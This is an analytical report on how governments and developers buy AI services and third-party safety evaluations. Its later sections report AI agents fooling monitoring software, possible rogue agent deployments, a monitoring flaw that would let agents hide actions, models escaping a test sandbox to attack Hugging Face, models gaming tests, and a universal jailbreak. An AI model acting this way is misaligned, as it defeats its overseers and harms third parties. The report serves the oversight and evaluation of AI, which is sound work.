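In practice the military depended on one developer at a time. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later called it a mistake that the department had been "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He was talking about Anthropic's Claude, which the military used on its classified systems. GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work that the Pentagon opened to more than 3 million people in December 2025, offered only Google's Gemini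 until ChatGPT and Grok joined it nearly nine months later (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

Security approval explains much of this. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and that Anthropic got its top-secret clearance only after 18 months of vetting. A developer with a contract ceiling of $200 million cannot do the work if its model cannot run on the network where the work is done.

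The dispute with Anthropic began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the mass surveillance that AI makes possible. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth replied on 24 February 2026 that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised these concerns.

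Three days later President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Hegseth also told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, this instruction would have covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which hold JWCC contracts. Anthropic could have lost three of its main compute suppliers at once, even if it had spread its contracts carefully among them.

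### What the courts decided

The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier must not be able to decide which military operations its product will support. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argued in court for the government that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage, as it summarises in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Michael had also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation.

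Anthropic produced evidence that it could not do this because it has no access to a model once the military has installed it. The government did not rebut that evidence. It then cited a different risk, that Anthropic might build unwanted behaviour into a later version. The Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before using it, but the government did not explain in its record why those tests would miss such a change.

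On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most points. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, and that the law behind the designation covers covert sabotage, not open disagreement over contract terms. She also struck down the order to contractors. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Anthropic had never contested this and had offered several times to help with the switch.

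The Pentagon had made a parallel designation under a second law. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can review that designation. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to suspend it in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority noted that Anthropic trains some restrictions into Claude, and thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear more of them. Judge Karen Henderson disagreed. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law describes.

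Both rulings stand because they concern different laws. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the surviving designation as binding, and warns that the government could now use the same law against other American companies whose restrictions it dislikes. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings of this kind since 2018.

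### What having four suppliers changed

The other three agreements made Hegseth's threat to leave credible, but leaving was still slow. In March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. By 10 September it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off Claude, according to Michael, and in October it told MeriTalk that it had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). The delay was not all technical, because the California court had suspended the order for part of that time. Still, the military relied for more than half a year on a company it had officially called a danger, during what the appeals court described as an active conflict.

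It is hard to say whether the replacements are as good. Michael claims that users of Maven, the military's main data-analysis system, like the new ChatGPT much better than Claude and find Grok faster than both. An anonymous official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. But the official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil rather than the models on it, since GenAI.mil does not let users build agents or connect a model to their email.

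The dispute raised concentration in the 2025 contract ceilings, whose HHI goes from 2,500 to 3,333 without Anthropic. It lowered the HHI of the classified work, because several models now do what one did before. The Pentagon has fewer suppliers under the 2025 contracts, but it is probably better protected against the loss of any one of them.

Having more suppliers also weakened the restrictions that Anthropic wanted, because a developer's ban on some use of its model limits a government only if every other capable developer has the same ban. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, with safeguards that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called "safety theater" in an internal memo. People who think elected governments should set such limits will see this as a benefit of competition, while those who doubt that the law has caught up with AI surveillance will see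 it as a drawback.

The case also shows that a large buyer can threaten more of a supplier's revenue than its own contract provides. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. The company told the court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone, mainly because other customers would leave. Another AI developer deciding whether to hold out for a restriction would have to consider this larger potential loss.

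### Evaluation bought by governments

The European Union's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models under the AI Act, divided a tender for technical help into six lots by subject. The tender was worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five lots each covered one danger: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and wider risks to society. The sixth was for evaluation software. The winners will help the office monitor whether developers comply with the law, according to the official notice, reproduced in lrvalstybe.lt's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

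A group led by the research organisation FAR.AI won the weapons lot, worth about €1.8 million. It will provide threat models, tests and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Its members include SaferAI, GovAI and SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats (SecureBio, 2026). The consultancy Technopolis Group announced its work on risks to society in *AI safety project work* (2026). According to both announcements, the work began around the start of 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

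Dividing a contract into lots spreads the work among several organisations if different bidders win them. Six equal lots with six winners would give an HHI of 1,667. But the AI Office has only one contract for each danger, so the HHI for each is 10,000. If FAR.AI's group overlooks a way to misuse a model for biological weapons, the team working on cyberattacks will not find it. A consortium helps only if its members check one another's work, and with €1.8 million to share, they are more likely to divide the work between them.

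Two governments may also rely on the same specialists. SecureBio had already won an award from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. Few organisations know enough about both biology and AI to do this work, so the overlap makes sense, but American and European assessments may miss the same things as a result.

In February 2025, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, selected Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers, as its first outside evaluator. Developers could choose whether to have Scale test their models and whether to share the results with the institute, so the selection gave Scale official approval but no guaranteed work.

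Four months later Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale and hired its chief executive. This gave Meta's competitors a good reason not to show Scale their unreleased models. Google and OpenAI both reportedly cut back their other business with the company. It is not publicly clear whether any developer used the testing arrangement. A government that approves only one evaluator can lose its independent option if a developer buys a large stake in that evaluator, and contract clauses about testing methods would not prevent such a purchase.

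### Spreading work or only eligibility

| Purchase | Rule | Eligible suppliers | Who got the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEDI | single award | 1 | almost nobody, because of the lawsuit |
| JWCC | framework with a tiny guarantee | 4 | small tests for all four; later split unpublished |
| IndiaAI, first round | lowest bidder first, others at the same price | 10 | three connected by April 2025, one with 79 per cent of their chips |
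| Pentagon AI agreements | equal ceilings | 4 | one developer for classified work until 2026 |
| EU AI Office | one lot for each danger | one winner per lot | each winner in its own field |
| US institute and Scale AI | approval | 1 | depended on developers volunteering |

Only the European lots divide the work by design, because each lot is a particular job. India's rule spreads work when the lowest bidder runs out of chips, so its effect depends on how large that bidder is. JWCC's framework and the Pentagon's equal ceilings make several suppliers eligible for work without dividing it among them. Under both, the work went at least at first where software and security approval already existed.

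Eligibility still has some value. It probably spared JWCC the kind of lawsuit that ended JEDI, since each of the four companies had won something, and it gave the Pentagon other suppliers to turn to after February 2026. But a government that wants a backup it can use within weeks has to pay for one. JWCC's test orders cost about $15 million, or 2.5 per cent of the first $600 million, and gave the department some experience of working with each supplier. The Pentagon could have arranged a similar backup for its classified AI work by getting a second model approved and giving it a small share of real tasks in advance.

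## Who supplies independent evaluation and how much they can do

A developer or government that wants a second evaluator has few to choose from. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there are a few dozen such organisations worldwide. Only some of them look for severe dangers in frontier models.

| Evaluator | Legal form | Main work |
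|---|---|---|
| METR | US non-profit | whether developers could lose control of AI agents |
| Transluce | US non-profit | research on how models behave |
| Apollo Research | private; descriptions differ | deception and scheming by models |
| Irregular | company | cyberattacks |
| Goodfire | company | how models work internally |
| Vals AI | company | performance in professional work such as law and finance |
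| Faculty | part of the consultancy Accenture | AI consulting, including safety testing |
| UK AI Security Institute | part of the British government | severe risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| CAISI | part of the US Commerce Department | national-security risks and standards |
| EU AI Office | part of the European Commission | supervision under the AI Act |

Most evaluators are non-profits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). CNBC mentions Apollo alongside METR and Transluce, while CEPA, a Washington think tank, calls Apollo a start-up. An evaluator's legal form affects where its money can come from. METR relies mainly on donations and has a small contract with the EU AI Office. Vals AI can sell shares, but its investors will expect a return, and much of that return has to come from the developers it tests.

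Private evaluators often focus on particular risks, as Brundage and colleagues note, so a buyer has less choice than the number of organisations suggests. For example, Vals AI is of little use to a developer worried about biological weapons. If 30 equal evaluators specialised evenly across ten areas, the HHI would be 333 for the whole field but 3,333 within each area.

Among the government bodies, the British institute has the longest public record, though it cannot force a developer to do anything. CEPA credits it with evaluating more than 30 frontier models and recruiting staff from Google DeepMind and other leading developers. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. It was also the only body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to assess Claude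 Mythos, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release.

Government institutes also depend on the private evaluators. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, says that the British institute, CAISI and the EU AI Office need outside expertise to fulfil their basic mandates. METR helps the EU AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI, and lists the British institute among its funders. If METR and a government both assess a developer, the two assessments could therefore rely partly on the same people's methods.

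### What 75 system cards show

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model and the tests it went through. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traced every evaluation cited in 75 of these cards to the organisation that did it and to that organisation's funders. It counted 519 evaluations, of which developers did 68 per cent themselves. That leaves about 166 by outsiders, or just over two per card.

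The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and developers fund some of the evaluators they use. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders pays for the outside evaluations. According to the study, their funding is significantly more concentrated than it would be if it were allocated by chance.

Researchers need to compare measured concentration with chance because random allocation is uneven too. Suppose 20 equal grants each come from one of ten funders, picked at random. If every funder made exactly two grants, the HHI would be 1,000, but random picking gives an average of 1,450 because some funders make several grants and others none. An observed HHI of 1,450 would therefore not be evidence of unusual concentration. The usual test repeats the random allocation thousands of times and counts how often the HHI is at least as high as the real one.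 If that almost never happens, chance is a poor explanation for the real figure.

That result does not show the cause. A few foundations may be richer than the others, or may have become interested in AI safety earlier. Either could produce more concentration than chance would, without anyone trying to control the field. Whatever the cause, evaluators face the same practical risk, because one funder's change of priorities could affect several of them at once.

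The study can count only evaluations that developers, evaluators or funders disclose. It would miss a classified government test, and any confidential assessment or independent work that the developer's card doesn't mention. Developers also leave out internal tests, probably many more of them, so the true internal share could be higher or lower than 68 per cent. Each evaluation counts once, whether it took an afternoon or three months, so the figure doesn't measure how much work outsiders did.

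Outsiders contribute more on some subjects than others. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 third-party sources on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. It found the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial. A count based only on system cards would miss much of what outsiders publish on these subjects.

### Money has grown faster than staff

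METR secured commitments of about $71 million over six months of 2026, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The annualized increase is roughly tenfold, although a commitment may cover several years of spending.

METR's staff has not grown to match. It had around 35 employees when its founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was short of researchers, not money. Its job advertisements offered up to $503,000 a year. Even if it paid all 35 employees that much, the new commitments would cover their salaries for about four years.

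Other evaluators may well be short of money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money" and that evaluators need a viable business model. This fits Barnes's view if donors favour the best-known organisation. A less famous non-profit can't assume it will raise $71 million, and charging developers would affect its independence.

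Vals AI charges model developers for its tests, according to Inc. Russia. Its co-founder Rayan Krishnan compares this to a student paying to sit the SAT, an American university admissions exam. The company grew from 8 to 25 employees in less than a year and plans to hire another 10 to 15. It raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million, and its revenue has grown eightfold compared with all of 2025, according to Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation*.

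Most of that growth adds little to the supply of safety testing. Vals AI tests models on the work that lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors do, and keeps the tests secret so that developers can't train models on the answers. Customers use the results to choose a model. Vals AI also tests for cyber and biological risks, but it earns its revenue from comparing products, so it has most reason to expand those comparisons.

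### Experts and time

Evaluators need people who understand both frontier models and a particular danger, and AI developers want to hire the same people. American professors of philosophy, political science and economics have median salaries of $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much (Hashim 2026, *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*). METR can match such pay, but few universities or government institutes can. Developers also offer access to models and information that outsiders rarely see, which may attract researchers more than the pay does.

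Close work with one developer occupies much of this small workforce. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices in October 2026. METR's website lists 25 technical staff. If all six are among them, nearly a quarter of METR's technical staff are at one developer, and METR could not repeat the arrangement at four more companies without hiring.

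New laws will add to demand. Illinois requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its frontier safety rules, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Ordinary audit firms could probably check documents and procedures, but they would have to turn to the specialists to judge whether a test of a model's ability to make a pathogen was any good.

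A shortage of evaluators can also excuse a developer from using one. Under its safety framework in late 2025, OpenAI committed to outside evaluation only if it judged that a model needed deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the framework 25 per cent on having outsiders replicate evaluations.

Even evaluators with enough staff may not have enough time. SecureBio got four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model, so it reduced the scope of its assessment. At least 20 business days are often necessary, according to a standard that several evaluators have adopted. Testers told Axios that they sometimes get days where they used to get weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). More money wouldn't solve this, because an evaluator can't start until the developer gives it the model.

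The British institute had a similar problem with GPT-5.5. In six hours of expert work, it found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI then changed the safeguards. The institute had the skill to check the changes, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that it could not properly test the final version. OpenAI said that its own external testing had confirmed the fix.

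### Harder and more expensive tests

Evaluators need tasks that the best models can't yet do, and they are running out of them. METR estimates a model's capability from the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a human programmer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026) reported an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66. The range was so wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too little evidence of the model's limits.

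Longer tasks cost more to build. METR has assumed an hourly rate of $150 for skilled engineers. At that rate, paying one person to complete a 12-hour task costs $1,800, and a 200-hour task costs $30,000. An evaluator would need many such tasks, and ideally would time several people on each one.

Running the tests is expensive too. In one METR experiment, six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, and each could spend up to $10,000 per run on computing and operations, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Checking the results also took expert time. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but METR found on closer inspection that their gains were random noise.

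Cheating by models makes that checking more important. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that some look for ways to pass without doing the task. A high score may therefore reflect a loophole, and a model may behave well only during the test. Staff have to read what the model did as well as record its score.

Tests of hacking ability may need materials that almost nobody sells openly. A developer asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, one that would require a model to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Published flaws are a poor test of whether a model can discover new ones, because it may have learned about them in training. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that each unpublished flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that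 the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them.

A test with 40 such flaws would therefore cost $2–4 million, up to 29 per cent of what METR received in 2024. The evaluator might not be able to reuse it for long, because software makers eventually find and fix flaws. One developer told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would be cheaper, but it could mean probing systems whose owners had not agreed to take part.

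### Secure facilities

An evaluator that holds details of unpublished flaws or has access to unreleased models is an attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used up a large amount of its credit. In May, attackers systematically probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, but it called the incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

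The models being tested can also be a threat. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment during safety testing and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An evaluator testing a model that capable must be able to contain it, and OpenAI had far more money to spend on containment than any evaluator has. METR said in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of AI agents hacking third parties during its evaluations.

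These requirements favour large organisations. A ten-person evaluator needs many of the same protections as METR or a government institute, but spreads the cost over fewer projects. A shared secure facility would reduce that cost, but if it failed, several evaluators could lose access at once.

### Who controls the models and the compute

METR's first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, shows how much a capable evaluator can do with good access. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. One METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, acting as a misbehaving AI agent. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the software that monitors agents, but would have been caught almost immediately if the software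 had also read the researcher's notes.

METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. Most outside evaluators could not have done this work because, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, they still have no access to developers' live internal systems.

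METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it free use of their models, which METR describes as significant. Donations could replace at least part of that support for public models, but money can't buy access to an unreleased model if its developer refuses. Even when developers agree, evaluators often share a single connection with a usage cap, Axios reports, so an evaluator may reach the cap before spending its own budget. Chan says evaluators have to stay on a company's "good side" because access is voluntary.

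*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes this dependence by separating authority over an evaluation's design from authority over its infrastructure. Design authority covers who decides what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority covers who controls the compute, data, funding and access to models, and whether a provider can withdraw them. Combining the two gives four arrangements.

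| Arrangement | Who designs the evaluation | Who controls the resources | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | mostly others | others | Kenya's institute in international joint tests |
| Dependent innovation | the evaluator | others, or no resources available | AfroBench, a test covering 64 African languages |
| Constrained independence | the evaluator | the evaluator, at least partly | Sunbird AI in Uganda |
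| Execution without design | others | the evaluator runs the tests | the EU AI Office in a joint test |

Adan and colleagues applied the framework to 12 African projects from late 2022 to the end of 2025. Evaluators who designed a test but did not control its infrastructure never had more than partial independence. Only two projects, Sunbird AI's speech recognition work and the South African project SAfriSenti, had high independence, and both controlled their own infrastructure. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions partly guarantee this result, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The sample is also too small for the pattern to be more than suggestive.

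The projects also show that compute is not always the main obstacle. Sunbird AI's study used only about 20 hours on advanced chips. A Spanish-led study of fetal ultrasound, which used scans from hospitals in five African countries, ran on a single consumer-grade chip, but no African institution designed the evaluation or analysed the results. The African hospitals lacked expertise and authority over the project. None of the 12 projects had access to a commercial model's internals or to any version before release, which is a further obstacle to evaluating frontier models.

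Richer countries can be in a similar position. Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests by the international network of government AI safety institutes. In each test, the institutes that led it also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third test, but the published reports don't record Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. The documents don't show whether either country wanted to.

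This division of work can affect the results. In the third test, the automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India had no institute in the exercise, and Kenya, whose staff could have spotted errors in Kiswahili, did not control the scoring tools. An institute that only contributes tasks adds expertise to a joint evaluation but doesn't run a separate check on the result.

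By the same definitions, METR would probably have constrained independence. It chooses its own methods but needs developers' permission to study their internal models. Adan and colleagues treat donations as resources under the evaluator's control, but free credits from a provider as only partly so. The British institute has public funding and runs its own tests, but it too relies on voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

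Developers have some reason to be careful about granting access, because an evaluator who can see all of a model's internals could leak valuable trade secrets. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes running the model on hardware that keeps data hidden even from the machine's operator. Evaluators would study the model's internal computations through a standard interface that does not reveal its parameters, and further controls would limit what information could leave the system.

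Such a system could let more evaluators examine a model's internals without having to earn the developer's complete trust. The developer would still have to agree to connect its model, and do so early enough for the evaluators to finish before release.

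## How evaluation work is divided among evaluators

OpenAI announced pilot agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, on 16 November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will independently assess its models' alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends), its safeguards and its monitoring. Each evaluator will address a different question, and the terms of the agreements also differ considerably.

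### OpenAI's four agreements

The terms below come from the evaluators' announcements, press reports and OpenAI's own announcement as quoted on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz's blog.

| Evaluator | Question | Team and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | do models try to undermine their own controls, and would OpenAI notice? | six people, four months | relevant code, training data and results, unfinished versions of models | two reports, with redactions |
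| METR | how did a model misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run? | not stated | versions of the model from that run, records of its behaviour and of monitoring | findings, with redactions |
| Transluce | how good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | six weeks from early December; team size not stated | a handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | one report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
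| Goodfire | what happens inside models during training? | not stated | "deep access" to internal models and systems | mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings public |

Apollo Research has the broadest task. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training encourages models to subvert their controls, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can see the reasoning and rewards from training runs where OpenAI has them, and question unfinished versions of models. But this access covers only the claims, models and periods Apollo has agreed on with OpenAI.

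METR's main assessment covers a single run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful results). Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment covers less. The two have provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope.

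That second assessment would follow one that METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, carried out from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. Two people with good access found in three weeks what OpenAI's own staff had apparently missed, so team size alone is a poor guide to what an evaluator can do.

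Transluce will check the tests that OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and cheating. This is useful because OpenAI runs far more tests than outsiders can repeat, and a weakness in its tests could affect every model it releases. The two also plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 on how OpenAI uses test results in release decisions.

Goodfire's work is closer to engineering than to auditing. The company will monitor training runs and help OpenAI's researchers debug and align models. This work may make the models safer, but the public will have little reason to treat it as an independent check.

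### Interviews and publication

Apollo can interview only employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest others. If any other employee approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

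OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo would find it hard to tell which reason was behind a refusal, since training data that reveals a flaw may also be a trade secret.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce controls the text of its report and will publish what access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. If a disagreement persists, Transluce can take it to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings.

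The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction on Transluce. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and some models never come out. If Transluce found a dangerous flaw in one of these, the committee would learn of it but the public would not.

These terms are still better than some earlier ones. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on its monitoring, while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post on a June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. When a report discloses its own gaps, readers can at least judge how much confidence to place in a finding of no problems.

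According to Mother Jones, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigated the Hugging Face attack. They initially had only two days on site, which OpenAI later extended to six. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". METR (2026) says that the investigators did not see OpenAI's own report on the attack before publication, and that checking its claims was outside their scope.

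### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic had just made a similar pledge. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what they have missed. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, so he knows how such access works, but his dismissal may also lead him to judge the company harshly. Two other dismissed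 researchers made similar criticisms.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each evaluator. Evaluators need different access for different questions, but negotiating separately weakens their position. If METR insists on more access and Apollo accepts less, OpenAI can work with Apollo and still say that it uses outside evaluators.

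OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, says they get access to the tools and models most relevant to the safety claims they are examining. OpenAI also says the programme supports its commitment to independent assessment under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord and Altman's promise are separate, so OpenAI could be keeping one and not the other.

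The limits on access matter less for some questions than for others. METR can learn a lot about a training run from the model and its records without reading anyone's messages. But an evaluator who wants to know whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules needs to hear from employees whom managers have not selected. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four agreements covers that question. OpenAI had included it two months earlier in its priorities for outside assessment, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The priorities include whether staff followed the conditions of a safety case, a structured argument that an activity's risks are under control.

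By 4 December, Apollo had said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions. Four months of work by six people could end without an answer to the main question. That outcome would still be informative if Apollo explained which missing access prevented an answer, which its agreement allows it to do.

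### Anthropic and the other developers

In September 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement with the consultancy Accenture under which each company will contribute at least $1 billion over five years. Their combined contributions will average at least $400 million a year, several times the $71 million in commitments that METR secured over six months. The agreement allows Anthropic to work with other evaluators. Anthropic was also in talks with METR, and in October six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices.

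As a large consultancy, Accenture can supply many people to check procedures and records, and its subsidiary Faculty does safety testing. METR has more experience testing whether AI agents could escape human control. If Anthropic divides the work along those lines, the two will complement each other but will rarely check each other's results.

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. This makes it easier to compare the two companies, because the same people can apply similar methods to both. But a flaw in those methods could lead METR to miss the same problem at both.

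Google, Meta and SpaceXAI do not appear to have announced comparable embedded programmes. Google and Meta did take part in METR's study of internal AI agents, along with Anthropic and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks the four companies for giving it more editorial independence than it had in earlier work. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, is not one of the four. Meta also let Apollo Research test its Muse Spark model for sabotage, deception and attempts to escape oversight, according to Apollo's *Scheming research*.

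Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first in risk assessment, partly because it works with a varied group of outside testers. Between two editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth place overall, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade. Because the ranking covers much more than outside evaluation, a company's position is weak evidence of how much access it gives outside evaluators.

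### Covering more ground or checking the same claim

OpenAI mostly divides outside evaluation by subject. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside tests of GPT-5 in different areas of risk. In its September priorities, OpenAI expects several assessors to take different parts of a safety case according to their expertise. The alternative is to have two evaluators assess the same claim.

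Suppose each evaluator misses a given fault 30 per cent of the time. If two evaluators test the same claim and their errors are independent, both miss the fault 9 per cent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 19.5 per cent of the time, because the second evaluator misses it 65 per cent of the time when the first has missed it. Adding the second evaluator therefore lowers the chance of missing the fault by 10.5 percentage points instead of 21.

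Evaluators usually find more faults when they divide the work by subject. Suppose a model has one fault related to biological weapons and another related to cyberattacks, and a developer can afford two evaluators. If each takes one subject, they find 1.4 of the two faults on average. If both work on biological weapons, nobody looks for the cyberattack fault, and they find an average of 0.91 faults if their errors are independent and about 0.8 if the correlation between their errors is 0.5.

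A second evaluation of biological weapons would be better than a first evaluation of cyber only if a biological weapons fault mattered at least 3.3 times as much as a cyber fault (70 ÷ 21), or 6.7 times as much with correlated errors. This assumes both faults are equally likely and each evaluator is equally good at both subjects. The case for duplicating the biological weapons evaluation is stronger if the second evaluator specialises in biology and would miss most cyber faults.

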